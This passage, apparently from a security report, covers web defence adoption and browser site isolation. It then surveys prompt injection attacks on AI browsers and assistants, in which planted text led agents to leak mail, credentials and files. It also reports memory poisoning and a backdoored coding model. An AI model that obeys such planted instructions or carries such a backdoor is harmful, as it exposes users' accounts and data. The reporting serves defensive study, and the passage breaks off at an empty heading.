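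On average, 41.2% of the sites used at least one library or Flash file with a known vulnerability, and sites took 531.2 days to replace a vulnerable library version after a patch came out. They took this long even though replacing a library is usually far less work than rewriting a site for a strict script policy.

Inaccurate vulnerability reports caused part of the delay. The team tested 27 public reports and found that 13 listed the wrong versions. When a report left out vulnerable versions, sites took 701.2 days to update, against an estimated 510 if the report had been correct. Accurate reports would therefore have shortened the delay by about six months, but it would still have been well over a year. As with the unchecked messages, a site that uses a vulnerable version isn't always vulnerable itself, because attackers can exploit some of these flaws only if the site uses the library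 in a particular way.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The newest large count is *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* by Scott Helme (2026), a security researcher whose company helps sites monitor their script policies. On 13 June 2026, he requested the home pages of a million popular sites and got 819,002 responses. The table compares his figures, converted to shares of the sites that responded, with the 2016 figures from Stock and colleagues.

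| Defence | What the site has to do | Leading sites, 2016 | Top million, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing header | Send one header | 53% | 40% |
| Header that stops browsers guessing a file's type | Send one header | 47% | 38% |
| Header that makes browsers insist on encryption | Send one header, once the site is encrypted | 30% | 31% |
| Cookies hidden from scripts | Add a word to the cookie | Over 40% | 27% |
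| Content Security Policy of any kind | Send one header, whose content may be trivial | Under 10% | 21% |
| Script policy with one-time codes | Mark every legitimate script | Not measured | 5% |
| Trusted Types | Change the code that inserts text into pages | Did not exist | 0.04% |

The first column covers a few hundred of the biggest sites and the second covers hundreds of thousands of smaller ones, so the differences between them don't show a trend. In Helme's series, the number of sites using the framing header rose from 201,170 in 2022 to 327,918 in 2026.

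The choice of sites can greatly change these results. *You Get What You Sample* (Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino, 2026) scanned 500,000 popular domains in full and checked how well smaller samples matched them. Samples of the highest-ranked sites, the usual choice in this research, were off by up to 10.6 percentage points. Random samples from the popularity list were still up to 19.6 points away from estimates based on a broader crawl of 24.8 million hosts. Differences of a few points between studies therefore mean little. But the gap between 40% for the framing header and 0.04% for Trusted Types is too large for sampling to explain.

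Content Security Policy seems to be an exception, because it has spread quickly even though it is hard to deploy well. Helme counted 1,365 sites with a policy in August 2015 and 170,057 in 2026. The *Security* chapter of the Web Almanac, an annual survey of the web, reports a similar level for 2025, 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier.

But much of that growth comes from policies that don't restrict scripts. Sites have mostly used the header for simple on/off instructions, such as telling the browser to use encryption or to refuse framing. In the Almanac's data, more than a quarter of the policies on mobile pages contained only the encryption instruction, and three quarters of all policies were no longer than 86 characters, which leaves little room for a list of trusted scripts.

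Of the policies that addressed scripts, 92% still included the permission that Weichselbaum and colleagues had found in most policies nine years earlier. Helme's figure is only 46.8%, probably because he divides by all policies, including those with no rules for scripts. Use of one-time codes rose from under 1% of script rules in 2016 to about 20% in 2025. Browsers ignore the permission when a policy also uses these codes, so some of the 92% are stronger than they look. Even so, roughly seven in ten script rules let injected scripts run.

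### Protection that someone else turns on

Ease of use doesn't fully explain which defences websites adopted. Since 2019, browsers have been able to label each request with where it came from, such as the same site or a different one. All the major browsers now do this by default, and a server needs only a short rule to refuse forged requests based on these labels. When Google applied such a rule to more than 500 of its services, about 3% of the addresses needed an exemption. Yet Bernardo and colleagues tested the top million sites in the summer of 2025 and found such rules on only 0.23%. Google and Meta ran 26 of the 28 protected sites in the top thousand.

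The researchers suggest two reasons. Sites already had other defences against many of the same attacks, and most popular web frameworks, the ready-made software that developers build sites on, had no such rule built in. Developers had to learn about the labels and write the rule by hand. The exceptions support this explanation. One rule appeared on 196 sites, most of them forums running the vBulletin program, and the forums' owners probably made no decision about it.

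Same-site cookies are the clearest case. After four years as an option, they had reached very few sites. In early 2020, as Chrome began to enforce its new default, the share of leading sites that left their cookies unlabelled fell only from 98% to 90%, and about half of the sites that added labels did so to turn the protection off. A larger study, also summarised by Bernardo and colleagues, found that 18.94% of sites had set a label by March 2021. Chrome's default covered most of the others without any work by the sites.

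Hosting companies can have a similar effect. Helme found a header for reporting network errors on 289,021 sites, and about 97% of them sent the reports to Cloudflare, which turns the feature on for its customers. Settings that are easy to turn on can also stay in use after they stop being useful. About 163,000 sites, more than in 2022, still send a header to control a browser filter that no longer exists.

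Agent makers face the same choice between defences that every website must adopt and defences built into the agent. The first kind could take decades to reach most users, if it ever does, while the second could reach users of a widely used agent with its next update.

### Flaws, attacks and harm

None of these studies measured how many people were hurt. MITRE's ranking of dangerous weaknesses combines how often a weakness appears in public vulnerability records with the average severity of those flaws, so it doesn't measure this either. The 2025 list drew on 39,080 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

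The ranking changes when it includes only flaws that attackers have used. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026), which covers 182 such flaws, cross-site scripting drops from first to tenth, and request forgery, which was third, drops off the list. Flaws that let an attacker run commands on the server rank first.

MITRE offers several possible reasons. Scanning tools find some kinds of flaw easily, which would inflate the number of reports, and attackers prefer flaws that give them more control. Both would mean that scripting flaws do less damage than their first place suggests. But defenders may also miss some attacks, in which case the list of exploited flaws is too short. The records mostly cover software that many customers install, so a flaw in one bank's own website would seldom appear in either ranking.

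Another problem with counting vulnerable sites is that each site counts the same, however many users it has. Samy's worm reached a million users through a single flaw in MySpace, but a survey like that of Stock and colleagues would have counted MySpace as just one vulnerable domain in 2005.

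## Browser defences that held, and what they cost

Websites were slow to switch on optional protections, so the defences that reached almost everyone were the ones browser makers turned on by default. Of these, site isolation needs the most resources. It runs each site's pages in a separate process, which is a running program with its own memory that the operating system keeps other programs from reading. If a shop's page and a bank's page are in different processes, a flaw in the code that displays web pages no longer gives the shop access to the bank's page.

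### The design before site isolation

Around 2008, browser makers began splitting browsers into several processes. The main process kept its access to the user's files and devices. Other processes, with almost no privileges, ran the page engine, which reads a page's code, runs its scripts and draws the result. According to *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019), a paper by Google engineers, the aim was to stop attackers from installing malware through a flaw in the page engine.

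This design did much less to protect one site from another. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* lists the cases in which Chrome, until version 67, put different sites in one process. A page in a frame usually shared a process with the page around it. A user who followed a link usually stayed in the same process, and Chrome reused processes once it had too many. The hostile shop could therefore bring the bank's page into its own process by opening it in a frame or a pop-up window. After that, only the page engine's checks kept the two apart.

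But the page engine also handled the shop's code. An attacker who found a flaw in the engine could skip the checks and read whatever else was in the process. The attacker could also impersonate the bank in requests to the main process, for example to get the bank's cookies or saved passwords.

The experimental browsers OP, Gazelle and IBOS had already avoided this weakness around 2009 by putting each origin in its own process, but none of them worked with every website. One obstacle was `document.domain`, an old setting that merges pages under one parent domain into a single origin. Up to 13.4% of page loads used it, and merged pages need direct access to each other, which separate processes prevent. In 2009, Reis and Steven Gribble proposed separating sites instead of origins, because the setting never merges pages from different sites, and Chrome adopted this approach.

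Under this compromise, the student pages and the grading system in Barth's university example can share a process, because they are different origins but the same site. If a student's page exploited a flaw in the page engine, site isolation would not protect the grades. The main reason for the compromise has weakened since Google announced in 2022 that Chrome would stop supporting the setting by default. But separating origins would still require more processes, and each one uses memory.

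### Frames in separate processes

Frames were the hardest part of building site isolation. A news page may contain an advertisement from a second site and a video from a third. Programmers had written page engines assuming that all of a page's frames were in the same memory, where any function could loop through them. With site isolation, the three sites run in three processes, and the browser has to make them behave like one page.

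Each process holds the full documents for its own site's frames and a placeholder for every other frame. The same-origin policy lets a page do a few things to another site's frame, such as sending it a message. When a script sends a message, the page engine finds the placeholder and passes the message to the main process, which forwards it to the process that holds the real frame. The placeholder contains the frame's name and a few settings, but not its full address, because addresses can contain secrets.

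To draw the page, each process renders only its own frames, and another process combines the results. If the shop's process assembled the final image, an attacker who controlled that process could copy the bank balance from the image.

Even searching for a word on a page became complicated. The main process now collects matches from every process involved, and it must not reveal to one site whether the word appears in another site's frame. Google's engineers had to make similar changes to printing, screen readers and web developer tools.

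### Filtering data before it arrives

Separate processes would achieve little if the shop's page could request the bank's data. Any page can embed images from other sites, so the shop's page could use the address of the bank's account page as an image source. The browser would fetch the account page, find that it wasn't an image and display nothing, but by then the account details would be in the memory of the shop's process.

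Google's engineers added a filter, Cross-Origin Read Blocking, to the part of the browser that handles the network. It examines replies from other sites before they enter a page's process. The filter blocks web pages and data in JSON or XML format unless the server has given permission, because a page has no legitimate reason to embed these as images or scripts.

Servers often mislabel files, and many script libraries are labelled as web pages. A filter that relied on labels alone would have blocked 20% of replies. Chrome therefore also checks whether the beginning of the file matches the label, and lets the file through if it can't confirm the match. With this check, the filter blocks under 1% of replies, mostly without any visible effect. A site can make Chrome rely on the label by sending the header that stops browsers guessing a file's type. The filter still lets through images, videos,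 style sheets and scripts, because so many pages embed them from other sites.

The main process also records which site each process belongs to. If the shop's process requests the bank's cookies, the main process refuses and can shut the shop's process down, since a working page engine would never make that request.

Browser extensions weakened this protection. They could insert scripts into web pages, and those scripts could often request data from any site. The filter could not distinguish these requests from an attacker's, so Google changed the extension system and helped developers rewrite their extensions.

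### What site isolation cost

The project took Google five years and involved adding or changing almost 450,000 lines of code. About 350 people contributed, though 20 of them made 72% of the changes.

Users paid too, in memory and time. In October 2018, Reis and colleagues compared two equal groups of Chrome users on Windows, one with site isolation and one without:

| Measure | Without site isolation | With site isolation |
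|---|---|---|
| Page processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, heaviest 1% of use | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Page changes that needed a different process | 5.73% | 56.0% |
| Time until a page's first content, fastest quarter of loads | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same, when going back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Memory use rose by 9% to 13%, much less than the number of processes did, because each process held less. Chrome also saved memory by letting frames from the same site share a process, even across tabs. The delay before a page's first content grew by at most 2.25%. Chrome limited this delay by starting the new process while it waited for the network, and by keeping a spare process ready. Going back to a recent page slowed by as much as 28%, because the browser often had the page stored and so had no network wait during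 which to start the process.

Site isolation's memory overhead was much higher in tests with only one page open, reaching 89% for a gaming site that needed ten processes. Most people have several tabs open, which gives Chrome more chances to share processes.

### Why Spectre made it urgent

Site isolation was already in development when researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks in January 2018. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. A program can detect those traces by timing memory accesses and work out data it has no permission to read. Researchers showed that a script on a web page could read other data in its process this way.

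Before Spectre, the argument for site isolation had rested on flaws in the browser, which engineers could find and fix. With Spectre, even a page engine that applied the same-origin policy perfectly could leak the bank's page to the shop if both were in the same process. Processor makers were unlikely to remove the feature that Spectre exploits, because it makes computers much faster.

Browser makers first tried quicker remedies. They made the clocks available to scripts less precise and disabled a memory-sharing feature that scripts could use to build a better clock. This disrupted legitimate applications such as AutoCAD, a design program, and attackers still had other ways to measure time. They also changed how browsers translate scripts into machine instructions, which slowed some tasks by up to 15%, but researchers kept finding new variants of the attack.

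Google's engineers concluded that neither less precise clocks nor slower translation would be enough. With site isolation, they could assume that a script might read everything in its own process, and concentrate on keeping other sites' secrets out of that process. Chrome then restored the precise clocks and removed the slower translation, which recovered some of the lost performance. Makers of operating systems and processors still have to fix the flaws that let attacks read the memory of another process or of the operating system.

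Spectre therefore had a time to default of about six months on desktop Chrome, shorter than for any of the seven classes of bypass. But Google moved this quickly only because its engineers had already spent years building the defence for a different threat. If they had started in January 2018 and worked at the same pace, users would have waited until about 2023.

### Rollout in Chrome, Firefox and Safari

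Google introduced site isolation in steps. In 2017, Chrome 56 separated extensions from the web pages embedded in them, which affected only about 1% of page loads. Chrome 63 then let companies choose important sites to isolate, and those early users reported at least 24 problems. Chrome 67 turned on full site isolation for almost all desktop users in mid-2018, as eWeek's *Google Makes ‘Site Isolation’ the Default Setting in Chrome Browser* reported. Google received about 20 reports of errors in the feature, none serious enough for it to turn site isolation off.

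Google compromised further on phones, which have less memory. Since Chrome 77, released in 2019, Chrome on Android has isolated only the sites that users log into, and only on devices with at least 2 GB of memory. Mozilla began turning on site isolation for Firefox users in 2021.

Apple has taken much longer with WebKit, the engine of its Safari browser. In November 2018, *Changeset 238137 in webkit* (Niwa, 2018) turned on a partial measure for Macs in WebKit's development code, which starts a new process when the user moves from one site to another. Isolating frames came later. The Apple engineer Alex Christensen wrote in March 2023, in a WebKit mailing list thread titled *Site isolation* (Christensen, 2025), that the feature was beginning to work "in the simplest of cases". By July 2025 he had seen no progress on versions of WebKit for other companies' systems.

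WebKit's *Site Isolation* describes its developers' simple three-step plan: put each site's frames in their own process, fix whatever that breaks, and then recover the lost speed. In January 2025, they were still fixing what the first step had broken. At the start of June 2026, the WebKit developer Liu (2026) added a way to test WebKit as if site isolation were the default. A day later, Suzuki (2026), in *[Site Isolation] Enable MultiProcessBackForwardCache automatically when Site Isolation is active*, still treated site isolation as a setting that could be on or off.

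Apple was therefore still testing the change eight years after Google shipped it on desktops. Apple could afford the work, so either it gave the project a lower priority or an old page engine is very hard to take apart. Google took five years, so the difficulty was probably at least part of the reason. The delay also affects people who don't use Safari, because almost all browsers on the iPhone, including Chrome, run on WebKit.

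### Flaws before and after

Google's engineers found 94 universal cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker read another site's pages, in Chrome's security reports from 2014 to 2018. Site isolation contains such flaws because it keeps the other site's page in a separate process. In the six months before site isolation's mid-2018 release, Google received nine reports of ways around the same-origin policy. In the six months after, it received two, and site isolation contained both.

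The fall from nine reports to two is weak evidence by itself, because the numbers are small and researchers may have lost interest in flaws that had become less useful. More importantly, site isolation contained the two new flaws, although nobody had designed it for those particular errors.

Researchers also found flaws that site isolation didn't contain. An error in how Chrome assigned pages to processes let an attacker's page join the victim's process. Reis and colleagues also count 14 flaws that exposed images or other media, which site isolation had never covered, and five that revealed facts about a page in another process through the timing of events.

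WebKit's developers were still fixing failures of isolation between origins in 2026. Besides the Navigation API error that Apple fixed in March, WPE WebKit (2026) lists a flaw that let a malicious website reach message handlers intended for other origins. Neither notice gives enough detail to tell whether separate processes would have contained the damage.

Cross-site scripting, request forgery and clickjacking needed other defences because, as Chromium acknowledges, site isolation was never meant to stop them. A script injected into a bank's page runs in the bank's own process. A forged request goes to the bank's server, which the browser's process boundaries don't protect.

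### Cookies withheld by default

Same-site cookies take away the login cookie that request forgery depends on. A website can give each cookie one of three labels:

- "Strict" keeps the cookie off every request that another site starts.
- "Lax" makes an exception when the user follows an ordinary link. Without it, a customer who clicked a link to the bank in an email would appear to be logged out.
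- "None" restores the old behaviour, provided the connection is encrypted.

Since August 2020, Chrome has treated cookies without a label as "Lax". The shop can still send the forged request, but the bank receives it without the login cookie and treats the sender as logged out. Neither the browser nor the bank has to check whether the request looks suspicious.

Even without the two-minute exception, the defence wouldn't protect a bank that moves money whenever a logged-in customer opens a particular link. It also withholds cookies only from requests that come from other sites, so a student's page at Barth's university could still send forged requests to the grading system with the victim's cookie.

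Google wrote the code, but other companies had to do much of the work. Login services, payment forms and embedded tools often need their cookies on other sites, so their developers had to find and label those cookies. Chromium withdrew the change during the pandemic and Mozilla failed to keep it in Firefox, which shows how much a default like this can break.

### Keeping text from becoming code

Browser makers couldn't offer a similar default against cross-site scripting, because the browser can't tell an injected script from the bank's own scripts without the bank's help. Content Security Policy lets the bank provide that help. In its stronger form, the bank's server puts a new random code in the policy each time it sends the page, and the same code on each of its own scripts. The browser runs only scripts with the right code, which an attacker can't predict.

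This doesn't stop the client-side flaw that Klein described, because the bank's own script, which has the right code, inserts the dangerous text. Trusted Types deals with this case by making the browser accept only text that the site's approved functions have produced. A security reviewer can then check those few functions instead of the whole program.

Some web frameworks prevent much of cross-site scripting without a browser feature. React, which Facebook released in 2013, displays a visitor's comment as text by default, even if it contains a script. A developer who wants the browser to treat the comment as HTML has to use a property called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. The safe method is easier, so developers can protect their users without knowing about the attack.

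Google combined these methods in its own products, and its engineers report that scripting flaws became rare in applications built this way. This is good evidence that the methods work together, but few other organisations could easily do the same. Google writes many of its own frameworks, can require its teams to use them, and can search its whole code base for exceptions. Most sites have older code and fewer engineers, which helps explain why so few had adopted one-time codes or Trusted Types by June 2026.

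### Removing plug-ins

Browser makers removed Java and Flash because they could not make other companies' plugins follow the same-origin policy. Adobe announced in 2017 that it would end Flash in 2020, which gave site owners more than three years to replace their films and games. Many never did, and their content stopped working in ordinary browsers.

Reis and colleagues observe that attacks on page engines became more common as plug-ins, previously the easiest targets, disappeared. Removing plug-ins therefore also increased the need for site isolation.

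### Why these defences held

A common explanation is that successful browser defences share three features: code outside the exposed component enforces them, they are on by default, and browser makers pay for them. The table compares this explanation with seven defences, including some that failed.

| Defence | Enforced outside the exposed component | On by default | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
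| Site isolation | Yes | Yes, partly on Android | Google; users, in memory | Held, with known gaps |
| Cookies withheld from other sites' requests | Yes | Yes, in Chrome | Google and many websites | Held, with exceptions |
| Plug-in removal | Nothing left to enforce | Yes | Mainly owners of old content | Held |
| Frameworks that insert text as text | No | Yes, for sites that use them | Framework makers | Held where developers didn't override it |
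| Script policies with one-time codes | Yes | No | Websites | Strong, but rare |
| Less precise clocks | Yes | Yes | Browser makers and some applications | Did not stop Spectre |
| Restricted styles for visited links (2010) | Yes | Yes | Browser makers | Researchers found ways around it |

Being on by default explains how many people a defence reached, but not how well it worked. Less precise clocks and restricted link styles had all three features, at least in large part, and still failed. Browser makers left the secret in place and tried to block the ways of measuring it, and researchers found other ways. By contrast, site isolation moved the bank's data out of the shop's process, and Chrome's 2025 change to visited links gave each site a record only of the clicks made there. The cookie default likewise removes the borrowed authority from the request. A defence seems more likely to last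 if it removes what an attacker wants than if it blocks the known ways of getting it.

Frameworks complicate the idea that enforcement must come from outside. React runs inside the page it protects, and a careless developer can bypass it in one line. It still works because the page's developers are not attackers, and a safe default prevents most of their mistakes. An attacker who already controlled the page could ignore the framework, and only a limit enforced from outside the page would help.

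The claim about who bore the burden of these defences is the weakest part of the explanation. Site isolation was the only one whose burden fell almost entirely on the browser maker, and even it used more memory on users' computers. Much of the burden of the cookie change fell on websites, and removing plug-ins destroyed some of their content. The number of websites a default would break mattered more. Google's data filter became usable when its engineers cut the share of replies it blocked from 20% to under 1%. Mozilla was willing to build its cookie default, which was also enforced outside the page, but it broke too many sites. The defaults that survived are all weaker than their designers could have made them. Chrome separates sites rather than origins, its filter lets doubtful files through, and its cookie rule has an exception for links.

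We also already know how these seven cases turned out, so it is easy to find an explanation that fits them. None of the three features explains the timing either. In late 2017, site isolation was already enforced outside the page engine and Google had already funded most of the work, but it was still optional. Reis and colleagues write that the Chrome team accepted the extra memory use because attacks like Spectre were so severe and the other remedies were so poor.

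## How AI agents have failed in use so far

Google's engineers released site isolation when they did because researchers had demonstrated Spectre. Most of what the public knows about how AI agents fail also comes from demonstrations, in which researchers attack test accounts and report what worked. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, hostile text on a live web page proves that somebody is trying one, and a victim's loss proves that one succeeded. By December 2026, researchers had published many demonstrations and found thousands of hostile texts planted on web pages, but had documented far less harm to real users.

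### Strangers' text in mail, comments and calendars

EchoLeak was the first widely reported case in a major product. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an employee an email that made Copilot leak data only employees should be able to read, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. Aim Security told Microsoft in January 2025 and published the flaw in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

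In August 2025, the browser maker Brave reported a similar flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. According to SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack*, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden text in a comment led the agent to open the user's mail and pass messages from it to an outside server. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* mentions only the user's email address, but adds that Perplexity's attempted fix failed. In both versions, a stranger's comment on one site gave access to the user's account on another. Brave concluded that the same-origin policy becomes "effectively useless" once an agent follows such text, as quoted in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026).

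Brave later reported more flaws of this kind in Comet and in another AI browser, Fellou. According to Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers*, these flaws could have given a malicious site access to users' bank and email accounts.

Attackers can also put instructions in a link. In October 2025, the security company LayerX showed that a link could make Comet leak data from services connected to it. Perplexity at first decided that the report had no security impact, according to aicentral's *Open Sesame!*. A month later, another disclosure revealed that an internal interface in Comet gave access to the user's computer without explicit permission. Perplexity disabled the interface after publication, without announcing the change. HashJack, another technique, uses a link that leads to a legitimate website but carries instructions for the browser's assistant.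 The site's owner may have no way to notice the attack.

Google's Gemini assistant had a similar problem with calendar invitations, which strangers can send. Miggo Security found that text in an invitation could make Gemini reveal details of the user's private meetings. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported the flaw on 19 January, after Google had dealt with it.

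Some attacks work without hidden instructions. Iqbal describes a test where researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation. The shop might also have fooled a person, though perhaps less quickly.

### Claude's browser extension

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension that can read pages and act in the user's logged-in accounts. Researchers at Koi found that any malicious website could give the extension instructions without a click from the user. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that the extension had more than three million users and that Anthropic patched the flaw.

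The next flaw, ClaudeBleed, was harder to fix. Claude's extension accepted instructions from any script running on claude.ai, Claude's website, including scripts run by other extensions. It checked the origin of an instruction but not which program had sent it. In tests by LayerX, an extension with no special permissions made Claude share a file from Google Drive, copy source code from a private repository, and send an email in the user's name. LayerX called Claude a confused deputy, the same diagnosis Sitaker gave for request forgery in 2000.

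LayerX reported ClaudeBleed to Anthropic on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that received the instructions. Its 6 May update left that part in place and added a step for users to approve sensitive actions. LayerX bypassed the new step within three hours, according to aicentral. The extension has a mode in which Claude acts without asking, and LayerX could start a session that worked this way even for users who had chosen to be asked.

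Anthropic had added a check before the action, but the attacker could still give the agent instructions. Browsers' 2010 restrictions on visited links had the same weakness.

Later in May, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so an attacker could no longer write Claude's instructions. But three of the tasks read the user's mail, documents or calendar, and Manifold Security found that another extension could start them by faking a click. The browser labels each click as real or generated by a script, but Claude's extension didn't check the label. The user still had to approve the task in the default mode, but it ran silently in the mode without approvals.

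Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the cause under ClaudeBleed, which it described as "open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News (2026) examined the 7 July version, eight releases later, and found the same code. No patch had appeared by 14 July.

Manifold also found that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn approvals off. Anthropic replied that only the extension sets it, for tasks the user has asked to run unattended. The Hacker News agreed that outsiders could not directly reach the setting, though a future bug could let them.

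Neither problem depended on which Claude model the user had selected. Training the model to resist hostile text would not have helped, because the attacker's request reached the model through a channel the extension trusted.

### BioShocking

BioShocking, an attack that LayerX published in June 2026, persuaded AI agents that the usual rules did not apply. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle game that rewarded wrong answers, then asked ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude in Chrome to win it. All six agents copied login credentials from the user's work account on GitHub, a site for storing code, and gave them to the game's page. The credentials were harmless test data.

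All six products failed, so the weakness is not limited to one company's model or browser. However, LayerX published no success rates, so we can't tell whether the attack works reliably or succeeded only once on each product. The test also began with the user asking the agent to play, which an attacker would first have to arrange.

LayerX contacted most of the companies in October 2025 and Anthropic in January 2026, which gave them months to respond. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) says that, according to LayerX, OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's patch failed, and the other three companies never replied.

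LayerX recommends that agents ask for confirmation before reading from a logged-in account. If the browser enforced this confirmation, it would have interrupted the attack regardless of how the model interpreted the game. LayerX also suggests that agents detect when a page tells them that normal rules no longer apply, but a page that can manipulate a model into playing the game might also be able to prevent that detection.

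### Four findings in July 2026

Manifold's finding on forged clicks was one of four that appeared within about ten days. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) argues that in all four cases the model behaves properly and the parts around it fail. This explanation fits the forged clicks well but is less apt for the other three findings.

In the second finding, researchers showed that one email could plant a false memory in an agent that keeps notes about its user between conversations. That memory would then influence the agent's later answers and actions. In more than half of the cases, the agent saved the attacker's instructions without warning the user. The memory store worked as its designers intended, but the model had used it to save text from a stranger. CybersecAsia identifies the main target as OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and dates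 the paper to 6 July.

In the third case, Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep took an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and trained it on ten poisoned examples. The model then wrote code with a hidden security hole, even for requests it had not seen in training. The work took about an hour and cost less than £75. Because the fault was inside the model, a perfect boundary between web pages and logins would not have stopped it.

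The fourth case is a measurement, not an attack. PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as mail and file storage. In six weeks, 931 of them changed. Their makers added 1,686 tools and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, which help a model decide when to use a tool. The Dropbox connector went from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could. If a company reviews a connector only once, its agents may have quite different powers a month later from the ones it approved.

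### Attacks on several products at once

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs showed attacks on most of the leading AI browsers: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough to carry out an attack, and that the victim did not have to click. The attacks were much like those on Copilot and Comet a year earlier.

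In September, Forever Security published BragJack, an attack that affected the AI assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. Each assistant accepts commands from a web page run by its maker. Forever Security's browser extension took control of that page and sent commands as if they came from the maker. The extension needed only two common permissions, but the user had to install it first.

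The effects depended on what each company allowed its assistant to do. In Chrome, the researchers could read files on the user's computer and switch on the camera and microphone, but they could not direct the agent. They could direct the agents in the other four products, and in Comet they could also read files and browsing history. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes these as demonstrations, not attacks seen in the wild. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, before its discoverer described it publicly in March, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in Edge on 2 July. The findings for the other three products rely on Forever Security's account.

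For several of the 2025 and 2026 findings, both the date of the report and the vendor's response are public:

| Finding and product | Reported | Vendor's response | Time to a working fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Fixed on Microsoft's servers | Within about 5 months |
| BioShocking, Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed the report | None after 8 months |
| BioShocking, ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed | Under 8 months |
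| BioShocking, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | 30 October 2025 | No reply | None known after nearly 8 months |
| BioShocking, Claude in Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed | None after nearly 5 months |
| ClaudeBleed, Claude in Chrome | 27 April 2026 | First patch after 9 days, then a narrower set of tasks | Incomplete after 11 weeks |
| Forged clicks, Claude in Chrome | 21 May 2026 | Closed as already tracked | None after nearly 8 weeks |

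Distribution was rarely the obstacle. Anthropic published eight versions of its extension in under seven weeks without changing the code that accepted forged clicks.

### Hostile text on the public web

Three groups have searched live websites for prompt injections and found that people have begun planting them, mostly for purposes other than theft.

Khodayari et al. (2026) provide the most complete count of prompt injections on the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, from an October 2025 web archive, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. Many matches came from articles and tutorials about the problem, so two reviewers sorted them and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387.

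Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections found in the web archive. Many wanted to protect their content or detect visiting AI programs, and others wanted to improve their reputation. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and other visitor contributions, like the text in Brave's Reddit test. The archive leaves out most pages that require a login, and the search caught only familiar wording, so the true numbers are higher by an unknown amount.

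Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The injections were crude and the models were only summarising, so the low rates are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do to an agent with a login.

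Researchers at Google ran a similar search on several monthly archives of two to three billion pages each and published the results in April 2026. They filtered by phrase, had Gemini classify the matches and checked the remainder by hand. Most were pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, attempts at promotion, or text meant to keep AI programs away. A small number tried to steal data, and several tried to make agents delete files. Google judged these unsophisticated and found that attackers were not yet using published techniques at scale.

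The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not report how many pages were malicious or what share of the total they made up, so the increase could be a few dozen pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* discussed Google's findings alongside a report published the same week by the security company Forcepoint, and concluded that such traps were slowly filling the open web.

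Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reached the more alarming conclusion in March that attackers were already using prompt injection. It described 12 cases, including pages that tried to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money or transfer $5,000. It also described a page advertising a scam, first reported in December 2025, that made 24 attempts to get an AI advertisement checker to approve it.

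Unit 42 reported percentages but no total. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI program produce irrelevant output. Other aims included destroying data (14.2%), passing content checks (9.5%), promoting harmful sites (8.1%) and causing unauthorised payments (6.2%). Together, these four clearly malicious aims account for 38% of the sample, although another quarter falls under "others". Unit 42 graded texts by the instructions they contained, because it could seldom tell whether they had worked. A joke that tells an agent to delete a database therefore counts as critical. Google also found texts like that and thought they were unlikely to succeed. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which a page had fooled an advertisement checker in live use.

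An injection can be hard to define. For example, Unit 42's report opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted below it, but that notice is itself an instruction to any agent that reads the page.

Businesses seem to have used these methods before thieves did. Microsoft (2026) reported a growing number of "Summarize with AI" buttons that secretly altered an assistant's memory so that it would later favour the company behind the button. This commercial use came five months before the July experiment with planted memories. Users got biased advice, a harm that is hard to count and that few of them would notice.

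### Harm to real users

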